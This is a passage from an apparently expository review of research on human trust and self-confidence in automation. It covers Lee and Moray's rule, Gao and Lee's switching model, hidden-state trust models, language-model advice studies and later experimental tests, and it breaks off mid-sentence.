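Williams, Yuh and Jain built this kind of mutual influence into a model. At any moment, a player is in one of four hidden states, with trust either high or low and self-confidence either high or low. After each round, the model assigns probabilities to the next state:

P(next trust | current trust, current self-confidence, what just happened)

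P(next self-confidence | current trust, current self-confidence, what just happened)

"What just happened" covers whether collisions rose or fell, whether the round took more or less time, and how strongly the assistant altered the mouse's effect. The model is "coupled" because trust and self-confidence each help determine the next level of the other. A further set of probabilities connects each state to the decision to turn the assistant on.

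When self-confidence was high, the decision to use the assistant closely followed trust. Players in the high-trust state used it 89% of the time, and players in the low-trust state 10%. When self-confidence was low, players used it about half the time regardless of trust. This conflicts with Lee and Moray's rule, which predicts that players with high trust and low self-confidence would use the assistant most, because their trust exceeds their self-confidence by the widest margin.

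Williams, Yuh and Jain measured how well the model and the rule each separated the rounds in which players used the assistant from the rounds in which they didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the coupled model scored 0.72 and the trust–self-confidence difference scored 0.58. The model had an advantage, because it has 152 adjustable parameters and had already been fitted to data from the same 340 players, while the rule had only a cut-off to vary. Even allowing for that, the rule did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from the scores which feature of the model made it better.

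The model's account of why trust changes is harder to accept. It covers players with low trust and low self-confidence whose assistant was damping their mouse movements. If they then did better on both collisions and time, the model gives a 99.8% chance that their trust becomes high, and it gives the same chance if they did worse on both. The suggested explanation is that they credited the assistant when they did better and blamed themselves when they did worse. Both explanations are possible, but together they would fit almost anything. Some of these near-certainties may also come from a small number of cases, since there were 18 kinds of event to tell apart and ten rounds per player.

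In the simpler regression, which is more informative here, players who rated their trust 10 points higher rated their self-confidence about 2.4 points higher, other things being equal, and those who rated their self-confidence 10 points higher rated their trust 3.4 points higher. The two ratings tended to rise together, but only weakly. Some of this association may reflect people who give high ratings to everything, so it helps to look at the difference between the ratings as well as each one alone.

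### Human partners

An operator can also hand a task to another person. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared this with handing a task to automation in two simulated process control experiments. This is one of the few direct comparisons from this period. In the first experiment, operators gave more work to a partner they trusted more, whether the partner was human or automatic, but the pattern was weaker with human partners.

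Their second experiment suggests why. How operators divided work with a human partner also depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to that partner, but this made no difference with automation. For example, an operator who has just controlled the temperature poorly may hand the pump to a colleague partly because of what they assume the colleague thinks of them. The difference between trust and self-confidence leaves out this belief, so two people who trust each other equally well may share the work differently because of it.

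People may also hold machines to a different standard. According to the idea of a "perfect automation schema", they expect automation to be flawless and so react badly when it errs. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues describe earlier evidence for this idea as conflicting. They tested it in a simulated X-ray task by presenting the same kind of support as coming from an AI, an expert or a novice.

### Advice from language models

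A chatbot's output looks more like a colleague's work than a pump setting does, and users can adopt as much of it as they like. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. Before and after planning each event, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's from 1 to 7. They could ask for a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance, and did so for 81% of the events.

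An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between ratings) in confidence in the AI before the task multiplied the odds of asking for advice by about five, while the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about five. Opposite effects of almost equal size are close to what one would expect if people subtracted their self-confidence from their confidence in the AI, as Lee and Moray proposed for the pump.

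Afterwards, people who had asked for advice gained more confidence in the AI, and people who had declined it gained more in themselves. If this happened every time, each choice would make the same choice more likely next time. But the participants had chosen whether to get advice, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Colombatto and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 300 people, randomly assigning who saw AI advice for the second and third events.

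Seeing the advice raised confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also raised self-confidence, but their figures support this only weakly. Average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice. The spread changed, because with advice people who had started out unsure ended up somewhat surer and those who had started out sure ended up somewhat less so. By the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, the advice had no detectable effect on either kind of confidence.

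The researchers had also secretly removed three important steps from each AI plan. People who saw these plans included 18% of the missing steps in their own, compared with 25% for people who worked without advice. Their confidence in the AI still rose. In the pasteurization plant, a fault reduced trust because the operator could see it. A fault that nobody notices doesn't reduce trust, and people can come to trust an AI more after reading a fluent plan with steps missing.

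A language model can affect people's self-confidence even when it does none of their work. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, found that people were more confident in their own creative ability after seeing creative work they believed came from an AI than after seeing work they believed came from a human peer, although their skill had not changed. Reich and Teeny attribute this to social comparison, which means judging your own ability against someone else's.

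In a randomized experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. This changed how well their self-confidence matched their real ability. They also found that the effect was weaker when participants learned straight away whether each decision had been correct. An operator running a pump by hand gets that kind of feedback from the temperature gauge within a minute or so, while someone planning an office recruitment day with a chatbot may wait weeks for it.

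## A mathematical model of the switch to manual control

Lee's time-series model doesn't represent the moment of switching, and its weights are just those that best fit the data. By contrast, *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes decades of mainly conceptual models, often with components that are difficult to measure. Gao and Lee wanted a model that gave numerical predictions and also described a plausible mental process. They extended an existing theory of how people deliberate to an operator who must repeatedly decide whether to keep using automatic control.

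### Deliberation as a running total

The existing theory is decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. It describes how a person choosing between two options builds up a preference over time. The person's attention moves between the possible outcomes, and each moment of attention adds a little preference for one option or the other. When the running total passes a threshold, the person chooses. A low threshold gives quick decisions that chance can easily tip the wrong way, which is how the theory explains why people who hurry make more mistakes.

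Gao and Lee illustrate this with invented payoffs. Two things can go wrong in their plant: the automation can develop a fault, or a fault can interfere with manual control. An operator on automatic loses 500 points in the first case and gains 500 in the second. An operator on manual gains 200 in the first case and loses 200 in the second. If *w* is the share of attention that the operator gives to the possibility of an automation fault, and points measure what the operator cares about, then:

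value of automatic − value of manual = 700 − 1,400*w*

When attention is evenly divided (*w* = 0.5), neither option gains. If the operator starts to worry about the controller jamming and *w* rises to 0.6, the total moves 140 points towards manual each moment. If the operator then remembers a clumsy attempt at manual control and *w* drops to 0.4, the total moves back 140 points each moment.

The original theory ends when the person chooses, but a takeover affects the operator's next decision. It shows the operator how well they can run the plant by hand, and may keep them from seeing how well the controller would have done. Gao and Lee's model therefore feeds the results of each decision into the next.

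They also changed how preference grows. In the version of the original theory they started from, the level at which preference settles depends on how fast old preference fades. If automatic control is better by 0.2 and half of the old preference fades at each step, preference settles at 0.4. In the extended version it settles at 0.2, because they assumed that an operator's preference will match the true difference given enough time.

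### From the plant to the switch

The extended model starts with two capabilities, one for the controller and one for the operator working by hand. In the examples here, 1 means normal performance and lower numbers mean worse performance. The operator doesn't know these capabilities and has only a belief about each. When the operator can see how the controller is performing, the belief moves part of the way towards the truth at every step:

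new belief = old belief + (capability − old belief) / *b*₁

The number *b*₁ describes how poorly the display conveys performance. If *b*₁ is 1, the operator corrects the whole error in one step. If it is 10, the operator corrects a tenth of the error at each step. At 100, the simulated operators could barely detect a gradual change.

When the operator can't see the controller's performance, the belief drifts back to where it started:

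new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) / *b*₀

If *b*₀ is 1, the operator immediately returns to their initial opinion. If it is very large, the operator keeps their latest opinion almost unchanged. The same two equations describe the operator's belief about their own manual skill.

Trust and self-confidence then follow these beliefs:

trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × belief about the controller + random variation

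self-confidence = (1 − *s*) × old self-confidence + *s* × belief about manual skill + random variation

The random variation has a mean of zero and represents other influences, such as wandering attention. The rate *s* determines how much weight new information gets. A small *s* produces strong inertia, meaning that trust, self-confidence and reliance lag behind changes in performance.

The operator's preference, *P*, is trust minus self-confidence. An operator using automatic control switches to manual when *P* falls below −θ, and an operator using manual control switches back to automatic when *P* rises above +θ, where θ (theta) is the switching threshold.

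If θ is zero, this is Lee and Moray's rule. If θ is larger, operators stay in their current mode within a band around zero. Thermostats work the same way. A heater that switched on and off at exactly 20 degrees would switch constantly, so the thermostat may turn the heater on at 19 and off at 21.

### One fault and three operators

Suppose, for example, that *b*₁ = 2, *s* = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, with no random variation. The controller's capability suddenly falls from 1.0 to 0.3. The operator's belief about that capability and trust in the controller both start at 1.0, and the operator can see how the controller is performing.

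At the first step, belief moves halfway from 1.0 to 0.3, reaching 0.65. Trust then moves halfway from 1.0 to 0.65, reaching about 0.83. The table continues the calculation for three operators whose self-confidence stays fixed at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The last three columns give each operator's preference.

| Step | Belief | Trust | Self-confidence 0.8 | Self-confidence 0.6 | Self-confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
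| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.20 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.83 | +0.03 | +0.23 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.65 | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.52 | −0.28, takes over | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.43 | on manual | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.38 | on manual | −0.22 | −0.12 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.34 | on manual | −0.26 | −0.16 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.32 | on manual | −0.28, takes over | −0.18 |

All three operators saw the same fault and learned about it at the same speed. The operator at 0.8 takes over at step 3 and the operator at 0.6 at step 7. The operator at 0.5 never takes over, because trust can't fall below 0.3 and so the difference never falls below −0.2.

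Under Lee and Moray's rule, which has no threshold, the operators at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 would have taken over at steps 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The threshold has the largest effect on operators for whom the two options are close. It delays the operator at 0.8 by one step and the operator at 0.6 by four, and the operator at 0.5 never takes over.

Suppose this last operator really can run the plant at 0.5. Their trust settles at the controller's actual capability and their self-confidence is accurate, so neither is miscalibrated, but they still misuse the automation by relying on it when they would do better themselves. Staying with the automation may even be sensible if switching takes effort or carries some risk, but the model includes neither, so we can't use it to tell.

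### Handing control back

What happens after a repair depends on whether the operator can watch the automatic controller while working by hand. Gao and Lee give radar as an example of automation that an operator can always observe, since an air traffic controller can see how well it is working even without acting on its information. A photocopier's automatic sorter, by contrast, is mode-dependent automation, meaning that an operator can see how well it performs only while using it.

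If an engineer restores the controller to 1.0 just as the operator with self-confidence of 0.6 takes over, the operator will hand back control once trust exceeds 0.87, which is their self-confidence plus the threshold. When the controller's performance is visible, trust passes that level in four steps, or in five if the repair comes after trust has settled at 0.3.

If performance is hidden and *b*₀ is 50, the operator's belief moves only 2% of the remaining way back to its initial level at each step. Trust then takes 84 steps to pass 0.87. For most of that time, the operator does a job at 0.6 that the repaired controller could do at 1.0.

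The repair also has no effect on those 84 steps, because the operator's belief is drifting back to their initial opinion. If the controller were still broken, they would hand back control at the same moment, then see the fault and take over again seven steps later. The drift is more like forgetting a bad experience than learning about a repair. The model also omits the way real operators switch the automation on for a moment to see whether it works.

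The operator with self-confidence of 0.8 would need trust above 1.07 to hand back control, but trust settles at 1.0 at most, so they stay on manual even if they can watch the controller working perfectly. In the full model, their self-confidence would change too. If their real skill is only 0.5 and they can see their own results as well as the controller's, their self-confidence falls to about 0.56 within four steps of taking over. They could then return to automatic control, but they never do if their real skill is 0.8.

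This may help explain why Lee and Moray's operators kept using manual control when a disturbance made it difficult. They may have come to prefer the automation slightly, but not enough to pass the threshold. This explanation is less convincing for the operators who continued until the plant failed catastrophically, because such a failure should have greatly lowered their self-confidence.

Gao and Lee ran a similar comparison with many simulated operators. The controller outperformed manual control when it was working and did worse during faults. Being able to watch the controller made no difference until it recovered. After that, operators who could watch it returned to automatic control more readily than those who couldn't, who tended to stay on manual.

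They suggest that mode-dependence could explain a conflict between earlier experiments. In Lee and Moray's first experiment, trust did not fully recover after the pump improved, but Victor Riley, and separately Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, had found that people went back to using automation as soon as it recovered. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments used different tasks, so other differences could also be responsible.

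### Fitting the model to an experiment

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from another simulated pasteurization plant. See, Lee's co-author on the 2004 review of trust, had collected the data from 24 people who controlled two pumps and a heater to produce orange juice. Each person completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. Every trial began in automatic mode, and operators could change mode at any time.

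After six training trials, the second day had six trials without faults and then ten in which faults affected either automatic or manual control and grew steadily larger. The third day followed the same pattern with faults in the other mode. Half of the operators had the automation faults first. Half heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, while the other half heard noise that carried no information. The order of the faults and the type of sound together produced four conditions.

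Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 trials, giving the model the timing and size of the faults. For each trial, they compared the simulated and real operators by how many spent a given share of the time on automatic control. The model explained between 74% and 79% of the variance in each of the four conditions.

That is a good result, and in one respect the test was harder than the one for Lee's time-series model. Lee's model could use what an operator had actually done on the previous trial, whereas the simulated operators' histories had to be generated from the faults. But the result is about how a group divides between the two modes, so it doesn't show that the model could identify which individuals would take over. Gao and Lee also chose some of the parameter values by searching for a good fit to the same data.

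The model also produced levels of trust and self-confidence. Their correlations with the operators' own ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for trust and from 0.47 to 0.86 for self-confidence. The lowest figure was largely due to one person whose self-confidence fell drastically when the faults began. In the condition shown in detail, the self-confidence of both real and simulated operators dipped slightly when manual faults occurred, and rose most when they ran the plant by hand because the automation was faulty.

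### What the parameters contribute

Gao and Lee varied one parameter at a time, keeping the others fixed, to see what each did. They used the condition with informative sound in which manual faults came first, where the chosen parameter values explained 79% of the variance.

| Parameter | Value used | Variance explained with other values |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₁, slowness of learning from visible performance | 2 with informative sound, 10 without | 80% at 1; 35% at 100 |
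| *s*, weight of new information | 0.5 | 38% at 0; 77% at 1 |
| θ, switching threshold | 0.27 | 6% at 0; 4% at 0.7 |
| Initial preference for automatic | 0.3 | 75% at −0.8; 77% at 0; 29% at 0.8 |
| Size of random variation | 0.1 with informative sound, 0.2 without | 48% at 0; 65% at 1 |

The threshold matters most. Real operators usually used automatic control for all of a trial or none of it. Without a threshold, simulated operators switched back and forth within a trial, and with a very high one they never changed their initial choice. This is good evidence that operators need more than a slight preference for the other mode before they switch, at least in this plant.

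The evidence for the two separate delays is weaker. Setting *s* to 1, so that trust follows belief immediately, reduced the fit by only two percentage points. Setting *b*₁ to 1, so that belief follows performance immediately, slightly improved the fit. Either delay can compensate for the loss of the other. If performance stays visible and there is no random variation, swapping the two rates gives exactly the same path of trust.

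The study of people supervising search robots gives another reason to doubt that both are needed. Williams, Chapman and colleagues fitted models with one and two memory terms to each supervisor's trust, and the second term barely changed the predictions for anyone. Trust clearly has inertia, but it is harder to show that belief changes at one speed and trust follows at another.

A strong initial preference for manual control hardly changed the fit, because every trial started on automatic and operators soon saw how well the controller worked. But a strong initial preference for automatic control reduced the fit to 29%. In the model, this preference comes from operators' low opinion of their manual skill, and operators who never try manual control get no evidence against that opinion.

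The remaining parameter, *b*₀, determines what happens to beliefs when performance is hidden. Compared with a very low or very high value, a value of 50 improved the fit by 5% in one condition and made no difference in the other three. But in the example, if *b*₀ is 1, the operator at 0.6 hands back control after three steps, sooner than if they could watch the repaired controller. If it is extremely large, they effectively never hand it back. The figure of 84 steps therefore depends on a value that these data hardly constrain.

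Gao and Lee treated the automation in this experiment as always visible because operators saw it at the start of every trial. The experiment could therefore test *b*₀ only through the operators' beliefs about their own manual skill. Gao and Lee's prediction about mode-dependent automation comes from simulation and still needed to be tested in a separate experiment.

Anyone who wants to rebuild the model will also run into a problem with the random variation. The article gives its variance, σ², as 0.1 for operators with informative sound, and calculates the threshold as:

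θ = 1.9 × √(2σ²) = 0.27

With a variance of 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of 0.85. It gives 0.27 only if 0.1 is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. That reading also fits the behaviour better. With a variance of 0.1, chance alone would typically move an operator's preference by about 0.5, so it would constantly cross a threshold of 0.27.

With a standard deviation of 0.1, preference typically differs from its average by about 0.16. The operator at 0.5, whose preference settles at −0.2, needs a chance movement of only 0.07 to take over, so they probably wouldn't stay on automatic for long.

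### The S-curve from simulated operators

Gao and Lee also checked whether their simulated operators reproduced the S-shaped relation that Lee and Moray had reported in 1994. They did, and this curve fitted the simulation results closely:

percentage of automatic control = 100 / (1 + e^(−5.13 × (*D* + 0.09)))

*D* is again trust minus self-confidence. The slope of 5.13 makes the curve steep, and the bias of −0.09 shifts it slightly in favour of automatic control. When trust and self-confidence are equal, the curve gives 61% automatic control. This rises to 88% when *D* is +0.3 and falls to 25% when *D* is −0.3.

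The curve describes simulated operators, so it shows that the model can produce the right shape but adds no new evidence about people. It is also smoother than the model's switching rule. With a threshold of 0.27, an operator whose difference was exactly +0.3 or −0.3 would already have changed mode. The curve is probably best read as an average over periods in which the difference varied.

The model also suggests a different reason for the S-shaped curve. In the model, each operator uses either automatic or manual control, and averaging across many operators produces the smooth curve. The curve therefore need not mean that each operator gradually uses less automation as their trust declines. Two operators with the same small difference between trust and self-confidence can be in different modes because one was previously on automatic and the other on manual.

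### Where the model is too simple

Gao and Lee acknowledge that a single number is a crude description of capability. No standard measure existed, so they calculated capability from the faults alone and left out other disturbances that can make a plant harder to run. They also note that many real systems don't offer a simple choice between automatic and manual, and that the model covers only one operator with one piece of automation.

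They are also cautious about the model's fit, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit many patterns, including wrong ones. They argue that five free parameters are reasonable for a model that describes trust, self-confidence and reliance together, and they call for tests on data from other tasks.

Another limitation is that trust in the model rises towards a higher belief at the same rate as it falls towards a lower one. This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' finding that failures changed trust about three times as much as successes. The separate weights in the search-robot model of Williams, Chapman and colleagues avoid this problem, but that model leaves out self-confidence.

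### Trust as a hidden state

Many later models treat trust as a hidden state, which researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from what a person does. Gao and Lee use faults to predict switches. A hidden-state model can also work backward, estimating a person's trust from their interventions. Engineers can then use that estimate in a machine's planning, as *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) does for cars whose drivers may take over.

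Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, built a model of this kind from the behaviour of 33 students. The students supervised a simulated robot that picked up objects from grocery shelves. In each of 71 trials, the robot either tried to collect an object or asked for help. If it tried, the student could let it continue, or could interrupt it and move its arm with a joystick. The robot succeeded with 97% of the objects that were easy to reach and 75% of those behind obstacles.

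Like the penguin-game model of Williams, Yuh and Jain, this model treats trust as either high or low and estimates how each state affects reliance and how each experience changes the state. Trust hardly mattered with easy objects. Students let the robot continue 100% of the time when trust was high and 97% when it was low. With hard objects, they let it continue 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. Easy trials alone would therefore reveal almost nothing about a student's trust.

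Task difficulty also affected how trust recovered. According to the estimates, success with an easy object never restored low trust, while success with a hard one restored it 64% of the time. In Gao and Lee's model, trust depends on the controller's perceived capability but not separately on task difficulty. The newer result seems sensible, since success at an easy task is little evidence that a robot can do a hard one.

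However, the estimates for low trust are uncertain, mostly because students were seldom in that state. The standard errors are 15 percentage points for the 43% and 27 for the 64%. Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking for help with a hard object can repair trust. They estimate a 13% chance of this, with a standard error of 17 points, so the true chance could easily be zero.

A student gained 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 when it failed and got 0 for interrupting. Relying on the robot with a hard object was therefore worth 1.25 points on average. A student who interrupted out of general distrust gave up that average gain, although one who could see that the gripper was about to hit something might have been right to step in.

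A student who interrupts the robot also can't find out whether it would have succeeded. Mangalindan and colleagues record every interruption as a bad experience, because the student presumably expected a failure. As with mode-dependent automation, a person who keeps stepping in gets little chance to discover that they were wrong. But the model also uses the student's expectation as if it were evidence about the robot.

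To check that the hidden state was trust, they compared it with ratings the students gave after each shelf, which were not used to fit the model. The estimated probability of high trust generally rose with the ratings. Nobody chose any of the three lowest ratings on the 11-point scale, so the "low trust" state may describe wariness of the robot rather than real distrust.

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) added workload as a hidden state alongside trust. In its simulation, people searched buildings for gunmen while a robot advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. The model infers trust from whether people follow the advice, and workload from how long they take to respond. To separate the two, it assumes that workload doesn't affect whether people follow the advice. That assumption could fail if someone under pressure accepts a recommendation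 because they have no time to check it.

Neither of these models includes self-confidence. A student who gets better with the joystick may start interrupting the robot more often without trusting it any less, but in Mangalindan and colleagues' model this could only appear as a loss of trust. The model of Williams, Yuh and Jain includes self-confidence, and uses players' own ratings of it as well as their choices. Even so, it scored only 0.69 at distinguishing high trust from low and 0.62 at distinguishing high self-confidence from low, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

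## How well the rule predicts in later experiments

A full test of Lee and Moray's rule requires measuring trust, self-confidence and the choice of mode together, and few experimenters have done this since 1994. The few who have done so usually find that the ratings are related to the choice, but they disagree about which rating matters and how strongly.

### Early support outside the pasteurization plant

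Victor Riley ran some of the first follow-up experiments between 1994 and 1996. Patton (2023) reviews them in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, a doctoral dissertation that also reports three new experiments. Riley found that people were less likely to use automation when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in it, as the rule predicts. Making the task harder did not increase their use of it, and their accuracy by hand did not correlate with how much they used it.

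Riley's participants seem to have acted on what they believed about their ability, and those beliefs did not accurately reflect it. This suggests that experimenters cannot replace self-confidence ratings with a measure of skill. Patton cautions that Riley varied many things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis reported similar results in 2003 with a route-planning task. Participants could plan a route themselves or use an automated aid. They used the aid more when it was more reliable, and when their trust in it was higher relative to their self-confidence. People who planned badly by hand were again no more likely to use the aid.

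Trust minus self-confidence also depended on which method people used first, and was lower among those who started with the automation. Under the rule, then, starting by hand should lead to more use of the automation later. But Moray and colleagues had found in 2000 that operators who started by hand felt more confident in themselves, which should lead to less use unless their trust rose as well. Patton later tested directly how starting order affects use.

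### Two experiments in which only trust mattered

In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, Drzakowski (2005) had 253 undergraduates search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with the option of using an automatic screener. Students used the screener more when they trusted it and when they had positive feelings towards it. Self-efficacy had no significant effect and did not interact significantly with trust.

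The missing interaction is little evidence against the rule. An interaction would mean that trust matters more at some levels of self-efficacy than at others. When Lee and Moray subtract self-confidence from trust, they assume that one more point of trust changes the difference by the same amount whatever the person's self-confidence. The rule therefore implies that trust and self-confidence have separate effects in opposite directions, with at most a small interaction where the S-curve flattens out.

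The missing effect of self-efficacy is a bigger problem, because students who thought they were good at spotting knives should have used the screener less. When Patton asked people about both self-efficacy and self-confidence in a later experiment, their answers correlated at .89, so measuring one instead of the other probably doesn't explain the result.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested the rule in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors, judging from the length of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty. They first worked alone and rated their confidence in their decisions. Then they trained with an aid that showed a red or green cue under each picture, rated their trust in it, and judged another 200 pictures with its help.

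Half of the students had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the other half had one that was right 70% of the time. Working alone, the students were right about 81% of the time. Those with the better aid should therefore have relied on it heavily, and those with the worse one should have made their own decisions.

On a five-point scale, the students' confidence in their own decisions averaged 3.48, and their trust averaged 3.35 for the better aid and 2.53 for the worse one. They clearly trusted the worse aid less than themselves, but they still followed it to some extent, and their performance fell to the equivalent of about 79% correct. With the better aid they reached about 84%, or 89% if they also learned after each decision whether they had been right.

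Students who trusted their aid more after training relied more on its green cues (r = .31), but not on its red ones. Confidence was not related to reliance on either kind of cue. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that their results do not support the rule. They suggest that the students treated the aid as a teammate, and so felt they should take some of its advice and also contribute something themselves.

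Alternatively, the students may have compared the aid with themselves one picture at a time. Someone who is right 81% of the time overall may still have to guess when a bar is of middling length, and an aid that is right 70% of the time is better than a guess. One rating of trust and one of confidence couldn't reveal such comparisons. But if the students had followed the worse aid only on those pictures, their performance should have improved, and it got worse. They may have followed it on the wrong pictures or been tired, since the block with the aid came last and was more than three times as long as the block without it.

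Patton's alternative explanation is that agreeing with an aid that is always on is a different decision from turning one on. The distinction is sensible, and the pump operators did choose between modes. But Drzakowski's students could also choose whether to use the screener, and self-efficacy didn't predict their choices either.

### Trucks and hostile ships

Patton recruited 155 students for the first of the dissertation's experiments, which simulated a warehouse. On one side of the screen, a truck slowly filled with packages, and the student had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. On the other side, the student matched barcodes. An aid that was 86% reliable could display the word "DISPATCH" over the truck. After trying the task with and without the aid, students chose whether to have it on for a whole block of trials. They made this choice twice, once with easy barcodes and once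 with hard ones.

Students who never turned the aid on rated their self-confidence far above their trust in it. The gap was smaller for those who turned it on once, and smaller still for those who turned it on both times. Workload had no clear effect on whether students turned the aid on. They reported a higher workload with hard barcodes and dispatched 57% of trucks on time, compared with 63% with easy ones. With hard barcodes, 60% turned the aid on, compared with 55% with easy ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

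The students' self-confidence also hardly changed between easy and hard barcodes, even though they did worse on the hard ones. In that case, the rule predicts no change in use.

The sign of the difference between trust and self-confidence was much less informative than its size. On average, students rated their self-confidence about one point higher than their trust on a ten-point scale, so the strict rule predicts that most of them would leave the aid off, but they chose to turn it on more than half the time. One reason may be that the two scales don't match. Another may be that the students gave up no control by turning the aid on, unlike an operator who hands over a pump. The aid only gave an alert, and the students still dispatched every truck themselves.

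Students who had started by hand turned the aid on 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who had started with the aid. De Vries and colleagues' ratings suggested a difference in this direction, but trust and self-confidence were almost identical in Patton's two groups, so the ratings can't explain the effect. Patton suggests that people who have first struggled by hand notice more clearly what the aid adds. As in the pump experiments, the choices may have influenced the ratings, which students gave afterwards.

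Patton used a harder task for the other two experiments. Participants steered a ship among several others and had to work out which one was hostile and whether it was hunting them or shadowing their movements. An aid highlighted suspicious ships. In the second experiment, with 51 people, the difference between trust and self-confidence correlated with use of the aid at .27, just short of statistical significance. In the third, with 90 people, the correlation was .32, so the difference accounted for about 10% of the variance in use. Self-confidence alone correlated with use at −.28 and trust alone at .12.

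The averages from the third experiment fit the rule better. One group faced 2 other ships and then 15. Their self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43 on a five-point scale, while their trust stayed at 3.2. Trust minus self-confidence therefore rose from −0.11 to +0.78, and use of the aid rose from 45% to 70%. The other group faced 28 ships and then 15. For them, the difference barely changed, from +1.18 to +1.16, and use of the aid stayed at 83%.

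An S-curve like Lee and Moray's fits these averages well. With *k* = −0.05 and *m* = 1.4, it gives 45% and 74% for the first group and 83% both times for the second. This is only modest evidence, because two adjustable numbers can fit four averages quite easily, especially when two of the averages are nearly the same. The number of ships also predicted use after Patton accounted for people's ratings, so some people may have turned the aid on because the screen was crowded. But trust alone would have predicted no change in use between 2 ships and 15.

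### Trust on its own

Many researchers measure only trust, and some treat use of the automation as a measure of trust. Patton collected 25 published correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used automation or followed its advice. They ranged from −.23 to .71, with a weighted average of .15. Patton's dissertation gives the average as .13 and .11 elsewhere, but with any of these figures, trust accounts for only 1% or 2% of the variance.

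Only six of the 25 correlations concern using automation rather than following its advice, and those six come from groups of 6 to 23 people, so the average is better evidence about advice than about takeovers. The six include the .71 from one of Muir and Moray's experiments and a −.16 from the other. Each experiment had only six operators, so even the .71 could be due to chance.

Trust was more closely related to monitoring. In studies that tracked where people looked, the average correlation was −.31, so people with more trust in the automation tended to check it less, as in Muir and Moray's experiments.

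The published version of the review, Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also describes the average correlation across people as quite low. In a separate analysis of experiments that varied the automation's reliability, Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence, their term for using automation or following its advice. An engineer who makes a controller more reliable and then surveys its operators' trust could therefore overestimate how much their behaviour will change.

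Trust can also fail to predict how much experienced operators use automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators managed four simulated tasks at once. They could hand any of the tasks to automation at any time, and prompts sometimes suggested that they do so. Neither their general inclination to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They also used it about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable.

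The type of task mattered much more. Without a prompt, the aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases, but system monitoring in only 24 of 68. They may have felt less able to manage resources by hand, but Ranes and colleagues did not ask about self-confidence, so this isn't a test of the full rule. The aviators also gave one set of trust ratings per trial for automation that did four different jobs, so they couldn't report trusting it with one job but not another. With only 17 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of trust.

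### How 10% and 86.5% can both be right

Lee's model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use, while the difference between trust and self-confidence explained about 10% in Patton's third experiment. These results are not directly comparable. Lee followed the same operators over many trials and included their past use and individual biases in the model, whereas Patton used only ratings to compare people who each made a handful of choices.

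An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two operators each complete three trials, over which their trust minus self-confidence rises from −2 to +2. One operator generally favours automatic control and the other manual. The table shows the share of each trial that they spend on automatic.

| Operator | Difference −2 | Difference 0 | Difference +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours automatic | 68% | 80% | 92% |
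| Favours manual | 8% | 20% | 32% |

Both operators respond in the same way to the difference between trust and self-confidence. A model that includes the difference and each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control explains all of the variance. The difference alone explains just under 10%, because most of the variation comes from the operators' biases. If an experimenter observed each operator only once, with the difference at −2 for the one biased towards automatic control and +2 for the one biased towards manual control, they might conclude that the rule works backwards.

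Yes-or-no choices add more noise. Suppose that people's real inclination to use an aid averages 50% and typically varies by 20 percentage points from one person to another. Knowing each person's inclination exactly would still explain only 16% of the variance in a single choice, because the rest is chance. With five choices per person, the maximum rises to about 49%. Lee measured how much operators used each controller over a whole trial, which carries more information than one decision to turn an aid on.

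The 10% figure is a reasonable guide for a designer who knows how much new users trust the automation and how confident they are in themselves, and wants to predict which of them will turn it on. Lee's figures are closer to how well a supervisor could predict operators' choices after watching the same operators for dozens of trials. None of these figures isolates the effect of the difference between trust and self-confidence on one person's behaviour over time.

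### The objection to difference scores

Psychologists have objected to subtracting one rating from another since at least the 1950s. One problem is that both ratings contain random error, and subtraction adds the errors together while removing some of what the ratings have in common. If the two ratings vary equally, the reliability of their difference is:

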